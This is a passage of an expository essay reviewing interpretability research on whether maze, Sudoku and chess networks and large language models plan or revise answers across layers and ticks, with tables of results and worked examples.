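Training can also produce the opposite pattern. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained an image model to turn a picture of an unsolved maze into one with the route marked in red. The route stays invisible for the first 68% of the process, then appears along its whole length within the next 2%. Medeiros compares this to a flash of human insight. But the training examples blend the unsolved picture into the solved one at a constant rate, so all the route's pixels should redden together. Any fixed threshold for "visible" would make this gradual change look sudden.

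### Three runs of each network

*Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) adds a long-term memory to the CTM, which a small transformer updates at every tick. The paper compares the new network, the CMM, with a CTM on the same maze task, each with 50 ticks and at most 10 million weights. The original CTM had 32 million. A maze counted as solved only if all 100 moves were right, including the waits at the end.

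| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM | 18.2% | 82.0% | 12.0% | 37.4% |
| CMM without long-term memory | 86.6% | 42.9% | 1.7% | 43.8% |
| CMM | 71.3% | 22.8% | 90.7% | 61.6% |

The gap between 37.4% and 61.6% is weak evidence that the CMM is better, because the best CTM run beat two of the three CMM runs. Any gain on mazes doesn't seem to come from remembering more. Regan and colleagues examined the transformer's attention on this task and found that the positions that produce the next activations attended only to a blank token, not to either memory. They attribute the improvement to the transformer's other layers.

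The CMM got 96.3% of single moves right. If its mistakes were scattered at random, it would solve only about 2% of mazes (0.963¹⁰⁰), so the mistakes must be concentrated in some mazes, with roughly ten in each maze it failed. Routes that are right up to some point and wrong afterwards would produce this pattern. Regan and colleagues used the same kind of loss as Darlow and colleagues, with 25 extra moves instead of five, so here too training favours routes that grow from the start.

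### Two small models that repeat their layers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, output every cell of a puzzle after each internal step, and their training scores all the cells each time. The main tests are Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, and Maze-Hard, which requires finding a shortest route through 30×30 mazes. Solving a Sudoku isn't planning in the sense used here, but it shows how these models arrive at an answer.

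Both models carry two sets of activations, y for the answer and z for intermediate work. HRM updates them with two separate networks. TRM uses a single two-layer network f for both and, as *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes, is more accurate. With x for the puzzle, its rules, in the notation of *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026), are

z ← f(x + y + z), several times
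y ← f(y + z), once

For Sudoku, TRM applies the upper rule six times and the lower rule once, and repeats this sequence three times per tick. It therefore applies f 21 times, passing through 42 layers, before it outputs an answer. Both models normally run for 16 ticks. Training makes a separate weight update for each tick, so every tick learns to output the finished answer from whatever state it receives.

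*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports scores of 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% on Maze-Hard for HRM, and 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme for TRM.

### Smooth on average, sudden in each puzzle

Ren and Liu found that HRM's loss, averaged over the test Sudokus, fell smoothly from tick to tick, as refinement would predict. On individual puzzles, however, the loss dropped quickly to a fairly low value, stayed there for many ticks, and then either fell abruptly to zero or never reached it. The average looks smooth because these jumps come at different ticks in different puzzles.

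In the puzzles with long plateaus, HRM's hidden state often lingered near a resting state that belongs to a wrong answer. Ren and Liu mapped one such puzzle by starting the network from many different states. Starts near the correct resting state led to the solution within one or two ticks, while starts near the wrong one left the network stuck for many ticks or for good. They then counted the rule violations in the answers along the way:

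E = Σ over rows, columns and boxes, Σ over digits, of max(0, count − 1)

On the line from the wrong resting state to the correct one, E rose slightly before it fell to zero.

For example, four cells could form the corners of a rectangle, each in a different box, with the rest of the grid correct.

```
correct        wrong
4 ... 7        7 ... 4
.     .        .     .
7 ... 4        4 ... 7
```

In the wrong version, every row and column is valid, but each of the four boxes has one digit twice, so E = 4. The table shows what happens if a solver corrects one cell at a time, starting with the top row.

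| Cells corrected | Row violations | Column violations | Box violations | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A solver that accepts only changes that reduce E would never make the first correction. HRM outputs all the cells at once, so it can change all four in one tick, and the loss then drops suddenly. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises E.

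They concluded that HRM guesses, and used this idea to improve it. They gave it nine versions of each puzzle with the digits renamed and took a majority vote among the runs that finished, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. A vote among ten snapshots from the same training run gave 64.2%. Combining both methods and adding some easier puzzles to the training data gave 96.9%.

The gain from extra attempts is weaker evidence of guessing than the plateaus are, because a depth-first search that ran out of time would also benefit from restarting with its options in a different order. The guesses also aren't random, since HRM and TRM always go through the same steps for a given input. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) argues that this limits their ability to explore alternatives. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports similar false resting states in TRM on several kinds of puzzle,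 and adds random noise to the hidden state at each step to help the model escape them.

HRM also loses some correct answers it has already found, though not on the hard puzzles it was trained for. On Sudokus missing only one row, or even a single cell, it often found the solution in the first ticks and then changed it to a wrong one, and it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. In a few cases it never solved a puzzle with one blank cell. Training with the easier puzzles fixed this, so the cause seems to be the puzzles HRM had been trained on.

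### Running for 512 ticks

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran TRM for 512 ticks instead of 16 on 1,000 of the hardest Sudokus. They tested two separately trained copies that use attention and an MLP version that mixes information between cells without attention.

| TRM version | Solved at tick 16 | Solved at least once by tick 512 | Solutions never lost again |
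|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, copy A | 59.2% | 87.5% | 859 of 875 |
| Attention, copy B | 52.1% | 72.7% | 719 of 727 |
| MLP | 74.4% | 91.9% | 919 of 919 |

Many attempts that looked like failures at tick 16 were therefore unfinished, but the late solutions didn't come gradually. In copy A, y changed by 88% of its size at the tick that solved the puzzle, compared with 24% one tick earlier. For 99% of the puzzles that this copy solved late, y changed more at the solving tick than at any tick before it. Earlier ticks also altered the output, but they changed y much less. In the MLP version, the hidden state z changed by almost the same amount 9 to 16 ticks before the solution as 1 to 8 ticks before it, so it showed no sign of getting closer to the solution.

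The solving times also look a little like repeated guessing. Of the puzzles that copy A solved late, a quarter were solved by tick 33, half by tick 62 and three quarters by tick 130. If each tick after the 16th had the same chance of success, a median of 62 would put the other two figures at about 35 and 108. The match is rough, and the chance must differ between puzzles, since 125 were still unsolved at tick 512. The dataset's ratings didn't show those 125 to be harder.

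I still don't think these jumps rule out refinement. An answer appears only after 42 layers, so a series of small corrections within one tick would look like a single jump. Sudoku also has chains of forced moves, in which one correct digit settles another until the grid is full, so even a careful solver's error count would drop sharply at the end. The most useful test would measure the share of already correct cells that survive the jump. Nearly all should survive if the model is refining its answer, while a fresh guess should overwrite many of them. Neither the loss nor the size of the change in y gives this share.

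### Mazes finish too early to watch

Comparing outputs from one tick to the next shows little about how these models solve mazes. Ren and Liu found that when HRM solves a maze, it nearly always does so in the first few ticks. Krishna and colleagues ran TRM on 1,000 Maze-Hard mazes, and its output matched the reference route on 790 by tick 2 and 800 by tick 3. If the routes grow piece by piece, they do most of their growing within the first two ticks, which have 30 layers each.

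At tick 16, 788 of TRM's 1,000 outputs matched the reference route. Of the other 212, 21 were broken routes and 191 connected start and goal. Seventy-five of those 191 were as short as the reference, so TRM found a shortest route in 86.3% of the mazes, compared with the 78.8% that matched the reference. This matters for comparing refinement with guessing, because a model that keeps a valid alternative route looks like one that is stuck on a wrong answer. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) finds that TRM's wrong Sudoku answers often keep changing when it runs longer, while the maze answers scored as wrong mostly stay the same. Part of the reason may be that each Sudoku has one solution, while a maze can have several.

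Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, examined the computation within each tick. They found that the answers after the first tick already contain much of the final solution. They also added noise to the activations of one maze cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed within one step of that cell along the route. For TRM's updates of y, 58% of the change stayed that close, against 2.6% expected by chance. By the next update of y, only about 4% did. Each update therefore writes mostly local information, which later updates spread across the maze. A model that assembles a route from local pieces would need to do this, although the experiment tracks how a disturbance spreads and not the order in which the model gets the cells of the route right.

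## A chess network whose chosen move changes from layer to layer

HRM, TRM and the CTM are designed to output a full answer at every tick, whereas a chess network outputs one move, after its last layer. The logit lens applies the network's output stage after each earlier layer as well, and the move it reads out often changes several times. In some positions, the move read out from an earlier layer wins, but the last layer replaces it with a losing one.

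The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. The full program runs a tree search outside the network to explore many lines of play. At each position the search reaches, the network supplies a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the game's result. In the research described here, the search is off, and the policy network, the part that outputs move probabilities, picks a move in one pass through 15 layers. Its developers trained it to match the full search's choices, so training reinforces anything that helps predict those choices, whether that is looking ahead or a good rule of thumb. Without search, it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024).

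The network is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares, and attention can copy information between any two of them. The output stage scores a move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores later moves on the squares those moves involve.

### Later moves of the winning line

In this research, each player's turn counts as one move, so the network makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the main network solved but a smaller Leela network could not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook move to h4 is checkmate.

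To find where the network stores the information it needs, the researchers changed each board slightly, for example by removing a piece. They chose changes that altered the main network's move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then copied the activations of one square at one layer from the run on the altered board into the run on the original board. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

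The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the square where the third move lands in the middle layers, and the square where the first move lands in the late layers. At layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues found that the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

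One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, carries much of this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. Setting the single weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. Information also travels from later moves to earlier ones in the tree network that climbs from the goal.

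Other heads seem to compute the effects of the third move. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 attend along knight, bishop or rook moves. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square, except for the link to the square the piece came from. In the example, this should hide that a rook on h4 attacks the king. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three moves.

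A probe given the square of the first move also predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

These results come from positions that favour look-ahead. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the network sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play per position, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

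### Seven moves ahead, and two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square had a clear effect in most types of puzzle. The seventh move was near the limit, since patching its square had a small effect and probes read it only slightly better than in a random network. Probes could also read the opponent's moves, but patching their squares had little direct effect.

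The results depended strongly on the pattern of squares in the line. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the network had just moved to and the third move landed elsewhere, and much less when all three moves went to different squares. Moves 3, 4 and 5 tended to show the same patterns as moves 1, 2 and 3, so the network seems to have learned something about sequences of captures that it can use at several distances ahead.

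In a single layer, this head can copy information to the first move's square directly from the squares of the third move, the fifth and, in some puzzles, the seventh. If the network built its line one move per layer, as the looped transformers follow a ring, information from the seventh move's square would need several layers to reach the first through the fifth and third. Cruz found some copying from the fifth move's square to the third's, so the network may link part of the line this way, but the direct copying means it doesn't have to.

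Cruz then looked for positions with two competing lines. The network had to give two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and be confident about how each line continued, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line. The head in layer 12 seemed to copy information within each line separately.

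So the network can represent two lines at once, and each affects the choice. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the network compares them, because the output probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one line's score automatically raises the other's probability. The result would be the same if the two lines never interacted before the output stage. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group shown. Cruz does not claim to have settled whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

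### Playing strength at each layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read a move out of every layer. The standard logit lens doesn't work directly on this network, because each layer rescales the activations after adding its result. To read a layer, they therefore switched off the computations of all later layers but kept the rescaling steps, then applied the usual output stage to all 64 squares. They checked the readings by making the layers play chess against each other, each always playing its top move.

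| Move read out after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input stage | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (whole network) | 2,268 |

In Elo, the usual chess rating, a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, then by only 89 points over the next five layers and by almost 1,200 over the last four. Bots that played each layer's moves on Lichess showed a similar pattern.

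The middle layers can do important work during the plateau, because the lens shows only what the output stage can already turn into a move. At layer 10, some of the most important information is still on the third move's square. The head copies it to the first move's square at layer 12, where the rating also starts to climb steeply. Look-ahead probably isn't the only reason for the climb, since the ratings come from whole games and not selected puzzles, but the timing suggests that it may contribute.

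### Reordering the moves

If the layers were gradually becoming surer of one choice, the leading move would stay in front while its probability grew. Two measures can detect this. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by checking every pair of moves:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Here is an invented example with three legal moves.

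| | Move A | Move B | Move C | τ with first row | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 45% | 35% | 20% | | 1.05 |
| Later layer, sharpened | 90% | 8% | 2% | 1 | 0.38 |
| Later layer, reordered | 20% | 35% | 45% | −1 | 1.05 |

Sandmann and colleagues computed both measures on 10,000 positions from computer games. The typical τ between a layer's ranking and the final one was negative in the early layers, stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. The typical entropy hardly changed with depth. They concluded that the network reorders its move preferences instead of gradually sharpening them.

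The measures probably overstate the reordering. In the puzzles whose probabilities Sandmann and colleagues list in full, the final layer gives most of the bad moves nearly the same probability, between 0.2% and 0.4%. The order of these moves is close to arbitrary, but τ gives pairs of them as much weight as any other pairs. A second version of τ, restricted to moves in the top five at some layer, gave nearly the same result, but it still includes many moves that end up nearly tied at the bottom. Meanwhile, the typical probability of the move the network finally chooses rose fairly steadily after the first few layers, and faster at the end, even though other moves kept overtaking it.

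In one solved puzzle that shows the overtaking, the solution is to sacrifice a knight on g3, force a pawn to capture it, and give checkmate with a rook on h6.

| Layer | Top move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input stage | Queen to f2 | 24% | 7% |
| 3 | Queen captures on d2 | 26% | 8% |
| 6 | Knight to g3 | 27% | 27% |
| 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49% | 19% |
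| 11 | Knight to g3 | 39% | 39% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
| 13 | Knight to g3 | 49% | 49% |
| 14 | Knight to g3 | 88% | 88% |

Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a progression through chess heuristics, from captures to checks to a positional rook move. But the rook move at layer 12 is also the third move of the solution. The output stage can't mark a move as belonging to a later turn, so if the network has stored "rook to h6" on that square as part of the line, the lens might show it as a move to play immediately. The top move at layer 12 would then be a later part of the right plan, not an alternative to it. One puzzle isn't enough to decide between these readings, but it does show that a change in the lens's top move need not be a change of plan.

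### Forgotten puzzles

In many positions, the correct move ranks first at some earlier layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They selected difficult puzzles in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues, but also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of its later moves in the winning line once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Forgotten puzzles also occur with other Leela networks.

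In one puzzle, the network favors the solution at an intermediate layer but ends up choosing a different move. The solution is a queen sacrifice on f1 that leads to mate. The network gives it a probability of 46% after layer 0, 60% after layer 11 and 88% after layer 12. The probability then falls to 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final output, where the top choice is a queen retreat to c8. Every other move in the position loses.

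The network's early layers favor captures, and the sacrifice is one. The network did not find it at layer 0 by looking ahead, because that layer is its first chance to pass information between squares. In the whole set, 77.9% of the correct moves are captures and 76.9% are checks, so a crude preference for such moves would sometimes rank the right move first by luck, especially with 15 readings per puzzle.

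Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found look-ahead, by their criterion, in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where they could run the patching test.

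The network can contain information about the winning line without that information being the reason it ranks the correct move first. A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the one connection in layer 12 removed the correct move from the top in 29.9% of them, against 9.8% when all the head's other connections were cut. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the share to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a control. These shares are lower bounds on how often the ranking depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes. The results support the claim that the network often computes the solution and then drops it, but they don't show how often it had preferred the correct move only by luck.

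In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of the result is better for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. This comparison is of limited help here because each estimate comes from a separate pass, with the new position as input. For the puzzle position itself, the average estimate is a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the correct move, the estimated chance of winning rises to 75.6%. Much of the information in the second pass was evidently missing from the first.

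### What replaces the right move

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was a learned prior, a tendency that is right on average in the training games but wrong in these unusual positions.

To measure such tendencies, they used the hand-written scores for king safety, threats and other features in an older version of the chess program Stockfish. For each layer, they computed how much its preferred moves would change a score on average:

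Δc = Σ over legal moves m of π(m) · Δc(m)

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives move m, and Δc(m) is the change in the score from playing m. Suppose a check lowers the player's own king safety by 20 points and a defensive move raises it by 30. A layer that gives the check 70% and the defensive move 30% has Δc = −5, and one that gives them 20% and 80% has Δc = +20. In the real network, the early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

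They then tried to reverse the shift. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network at the best setting solved 519 more and lost 129 it had solved before. Pushes in random directions had far less effect.

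The result shows that the network's preference for safety affects these choices. It is weaker evidence that the push uncovers an answer the network had already computed. With the same push, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten ordinary puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the overall figures, these percentages imply that roughly 240 of the 519 extra solutions came from the second group. Puzzles reward checks and sacrifices, so a network pushed towards aggression would solve more of them even if it had not already computed the answers. The stronger effect on forgotten puzzles suggests that the push both recovers earlier answers and helps the network find new ones.

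Sandmann and colleagues also checked that the training goal did not cause the forgetting. They ran the search that produces the training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. If such positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained to play the solution.

Each layer has an attention stage, which copies information between squares, followed by a feed-forward stage, which processes each square separately. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still ranked first after the last attention stage, and the final feed-forward stage demotes it. That stage can only reweigh the information already at each square, so it isn't finding a refutation of the sacrifice by following the line further.

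The Sokoban agent revised its plan when a wall or a blocked push made a route fail, and it replaced that route with a better one. In this chess example, the late change removes a line that works, apparently because of a general preference for safe moves. The same last layer adds about 600 rating points overall, and on solved puzzles it makes the correct move easier for the full program's search to find. Because a late revision can improve the average answer while making a particular one worse, its timing is weak evidence of whether it corrects a mistake.

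### Several lines side by side

The sequence of top moves is a poor record of planning, though it looks like a plan under revision. At each layer, the lens shows a complete choice of what to play now. It doesn't show a two-move line growing to three, and the top move at one layer is usually not part of the line behind the next layer's top move. In the knight puzzle, the queen moves ranked highest at the early layers are unrelated to the final solution.

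The patching and probing results give more evidence about the line itself. Probes get better at reading later moves as the layers go on, and their accuracy generally peaks around layers 12 and 13, so information about the line builds up. Some of that information then moves to the first move's square in time for the output. This looks more like a plan growing gradually than the changing top moves do. But Cruz doesn't report that the moves become readable in order, nearest first, which would be the sign of a line growing move by move.

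Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they replaced the network's attention and feed-forward stages with components built from many simple features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". They then switched off one feature at a time to see which ones affect the probability of each candidate move. The candidate moves relied on largely parallel pathways, and the information that decides a move built up over the layers at the squares where the piece starts and lands.

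In one position that Lin and colleagues traced, White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8%, behind a pawn capture with 35.8% and just ahead of another queen capture with 26.1%. They attribute this to features that give too much weight to defending White's pawn on g2. The error resembles those in the forgotten puzzles, but it comes from a single position in a different network.

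Most of the change from layer to layer is better described as several candidate moves gaining and losing support in parallel. The lens's top move shows only which candidate is ahead at each layer. The network's representation of the later moves in a candidate's line can also become clearer and affect that candidate's score, which resembles a growing plan.

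## Large language models answering in one forward pass

The chess network must pick its move in a single forward pass, meaning one trip through its layers. A language model also gets one forward pass per token, but each token it writes joins the input for the next pass, so it can work through a problem in text and use its earlier steps. Researchers call this chain of thought. To test whether pretrained language models also assemble answers across their layers, researchers make them answer without writing any intermediate text.

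### Two facts in a row

A model can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or by recalling an answer memorised from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Much as Lin and colleagues did with a chess network, they replaced the model's feed-forward stages with 30 million simpler features and traced which features raise which others on a given prompt.

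In this trace, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". A shortcut that skips the Texas features also contributes. The trace describes the simplified copy, so Lindsey and colleagues also edited the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

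Here the copied intermediate result does feed the next step, whereas the ring network of Sesodia and colleagues mostly failed a similar test. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that one intermediate result can also be used in several next steps. Once a pattern for "France" is active inside Claude, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their traces for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from that quarter. The Dallas case therefore shows that two-step recall happens, but not how often.

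### Second steps that start too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a larger sample, with questions such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". They tested six open models with 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they removed questions it could still answer when either the song's name or the word "performer" was missing. They read activations with a method called Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a second prompt that leads the model to describe it in words.

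They looked for John Lennon at the word "Imagine" and for Yoko Ono at the last word of the question. For the questions each model answered correctly, these are the average layers at which each name first became readable.

| Model | Layers | First answer (Lennon) | Final answer (Ono) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
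| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The order is the same in all six models, but the evidence for a sequence is weaker than it looks. Each average covers only the questions where the decoding worked, so the two columns cover partly different questions. Biran and colleagues also looked for Lennon at the last word, where the second step takes place. In three of the six models, including both LLaMA 3 models, Lennon could first be decoded there later, on average, than Ono.

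If the steps do happen in order, a model can run out of layers. Later layers may lack a fact that the early layers can look up, so if the first step finishes late, the second may be unable to retrieve the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. They took an activation from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and continued the run. This back-patching gives the activation a second pass through some layers, like an extra tick in a looped transformer. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

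These percentages come from a lenient test, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has up to 780 pairs, and some may produce the right answer by luck. The first step came later in failed questions than in successful ones, but only in four of the six models.

Other work suggests that knowing a fact is not enough to use it as a second step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them, but could succeed when one was real. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models that have learned both facts combine them reliably when the second step resembles second steps seen in training, and fail when it does not. The paper proposes looped transformers as a remedy, since looping aligns what different layers represent.

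### When the intermediate values are known

Natural text rarely has a fixed sequence of states between the start and the answer, as the ring task does. When a model writes the next sentence of a letter, there is no agreed list of intermediate states, so researchers can't easily check whether such states appear in order. Even the Imagine question has only one intermediate name to look for.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, tasks with known intermediate values. One task is a chain of equations, for example "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The intermediate values are 51, 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Across 500 such problems, the logit lens showed the early values in DeepSeek's earlier layers and the answer in its later ones, all at the position where the model has to answer.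 This is the closest a large pretrained model comes to the staircase in the ring networks, although this pattern is an average over problems.

DeepSeek solved 31% of these problems directly, and 61% when Brauer and colleagues put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Each dot gives the model another position to compute at but no extra layers, so filler can help with parallel work but can't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps. The intermediate values also spread across the dots in the same order of depth as before.

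To test whether the answer depends on what the model stores at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied those activations between problems that differed only in the middle value. This changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, but the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4%. The stored activations affect the answer, but most of the changes damaged the calculation instead of redirecting it.

### A rhyme word before the line

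Facts that a model recalls on the way to an answer are not a plan in the sense used here, and neither are the nodes of the ring. A rhyme word can be a plan if the model settles on it before writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

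They then edited these features:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green", trying each position in turn. The edit affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.
- They traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit".
- They added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the whole line. It ended with the added word in 70% of cases.

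The second result is the best evidence of planning, because the word at the end of the line influences the words before it. Some of the results with "green" needed much less preparation. In a poem about a bot, the model wrote that it "tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words do little to set up the last one. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their features missed some planned words, or the model does not always plan.

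The plan in these poems is an end point, and two candidates for it are active at the same time. Nobody has shown the words in between filling in from layer to layer, as the squares of a Sokoban route do. The model writes those words one forward pass at a time, with the end point already in place.

The experimenters' edits caused every change of plan reported in the poem study. They reported no case in which the model began a line towards one word and then switched to another by itself. The model did pick "rabbit" over "habit", but both were still candidates at the line break, so it wasn't revising a plan. The edits show that the line adapts when its planned ending changes, much as the Sokoban agent's moves follow an edited arrow. They don't show that the model would make such a change itself when a line is going badly.

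### A stricter test on open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that if a network always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far ahead even though the network doesn't plan. They therefore count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write a later word and also to write a context that leads up to that word.

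Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-weight model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". All the larger models had features for the planned word, and switching those features off made the models less accurate on the "an" cases. In this task, the planning reaches only one word ahead.

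The results were weaker for couplets, which require more planning. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but its new lines did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original lines did. In most of the couplets they traced, the model retrieved the rhyme sound only near the end of the second line. They found a few features that prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", and these had more effect in larger models.

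Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to choose words that led to its rhyme, while the Qwen models mostly retained the rhyme and fitted it in at the end. This may reflect a real difference between the models, but the studies also used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the new line made the new rhyme easier, while Lindsey and colleagues relied on individual traces and on how often the injected word appeared.

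### How many steps without written reasoning

Several groups have measured how well models answer when they can't write out intermediate steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions that chain facts that rarely occur together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The filler in the table is a count from 1 to 300.

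| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on questions requiring four facts. Gemini's hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer returned with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a slightly under 10% chance that the Gemini figures are significantly too high.

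The number of steps a model can chain depends partly on whether it has to recall the facts or can read them in the prompt. When Greenblatt put the necessary lookup tables in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 chained two or three steps perfectly and chained four correctly more than 75% of the time. Its layers can evidently carry out four lookups in sequence, so its failures on recalled facts must have a different cause, such as the facts being hard to access from the later layers.

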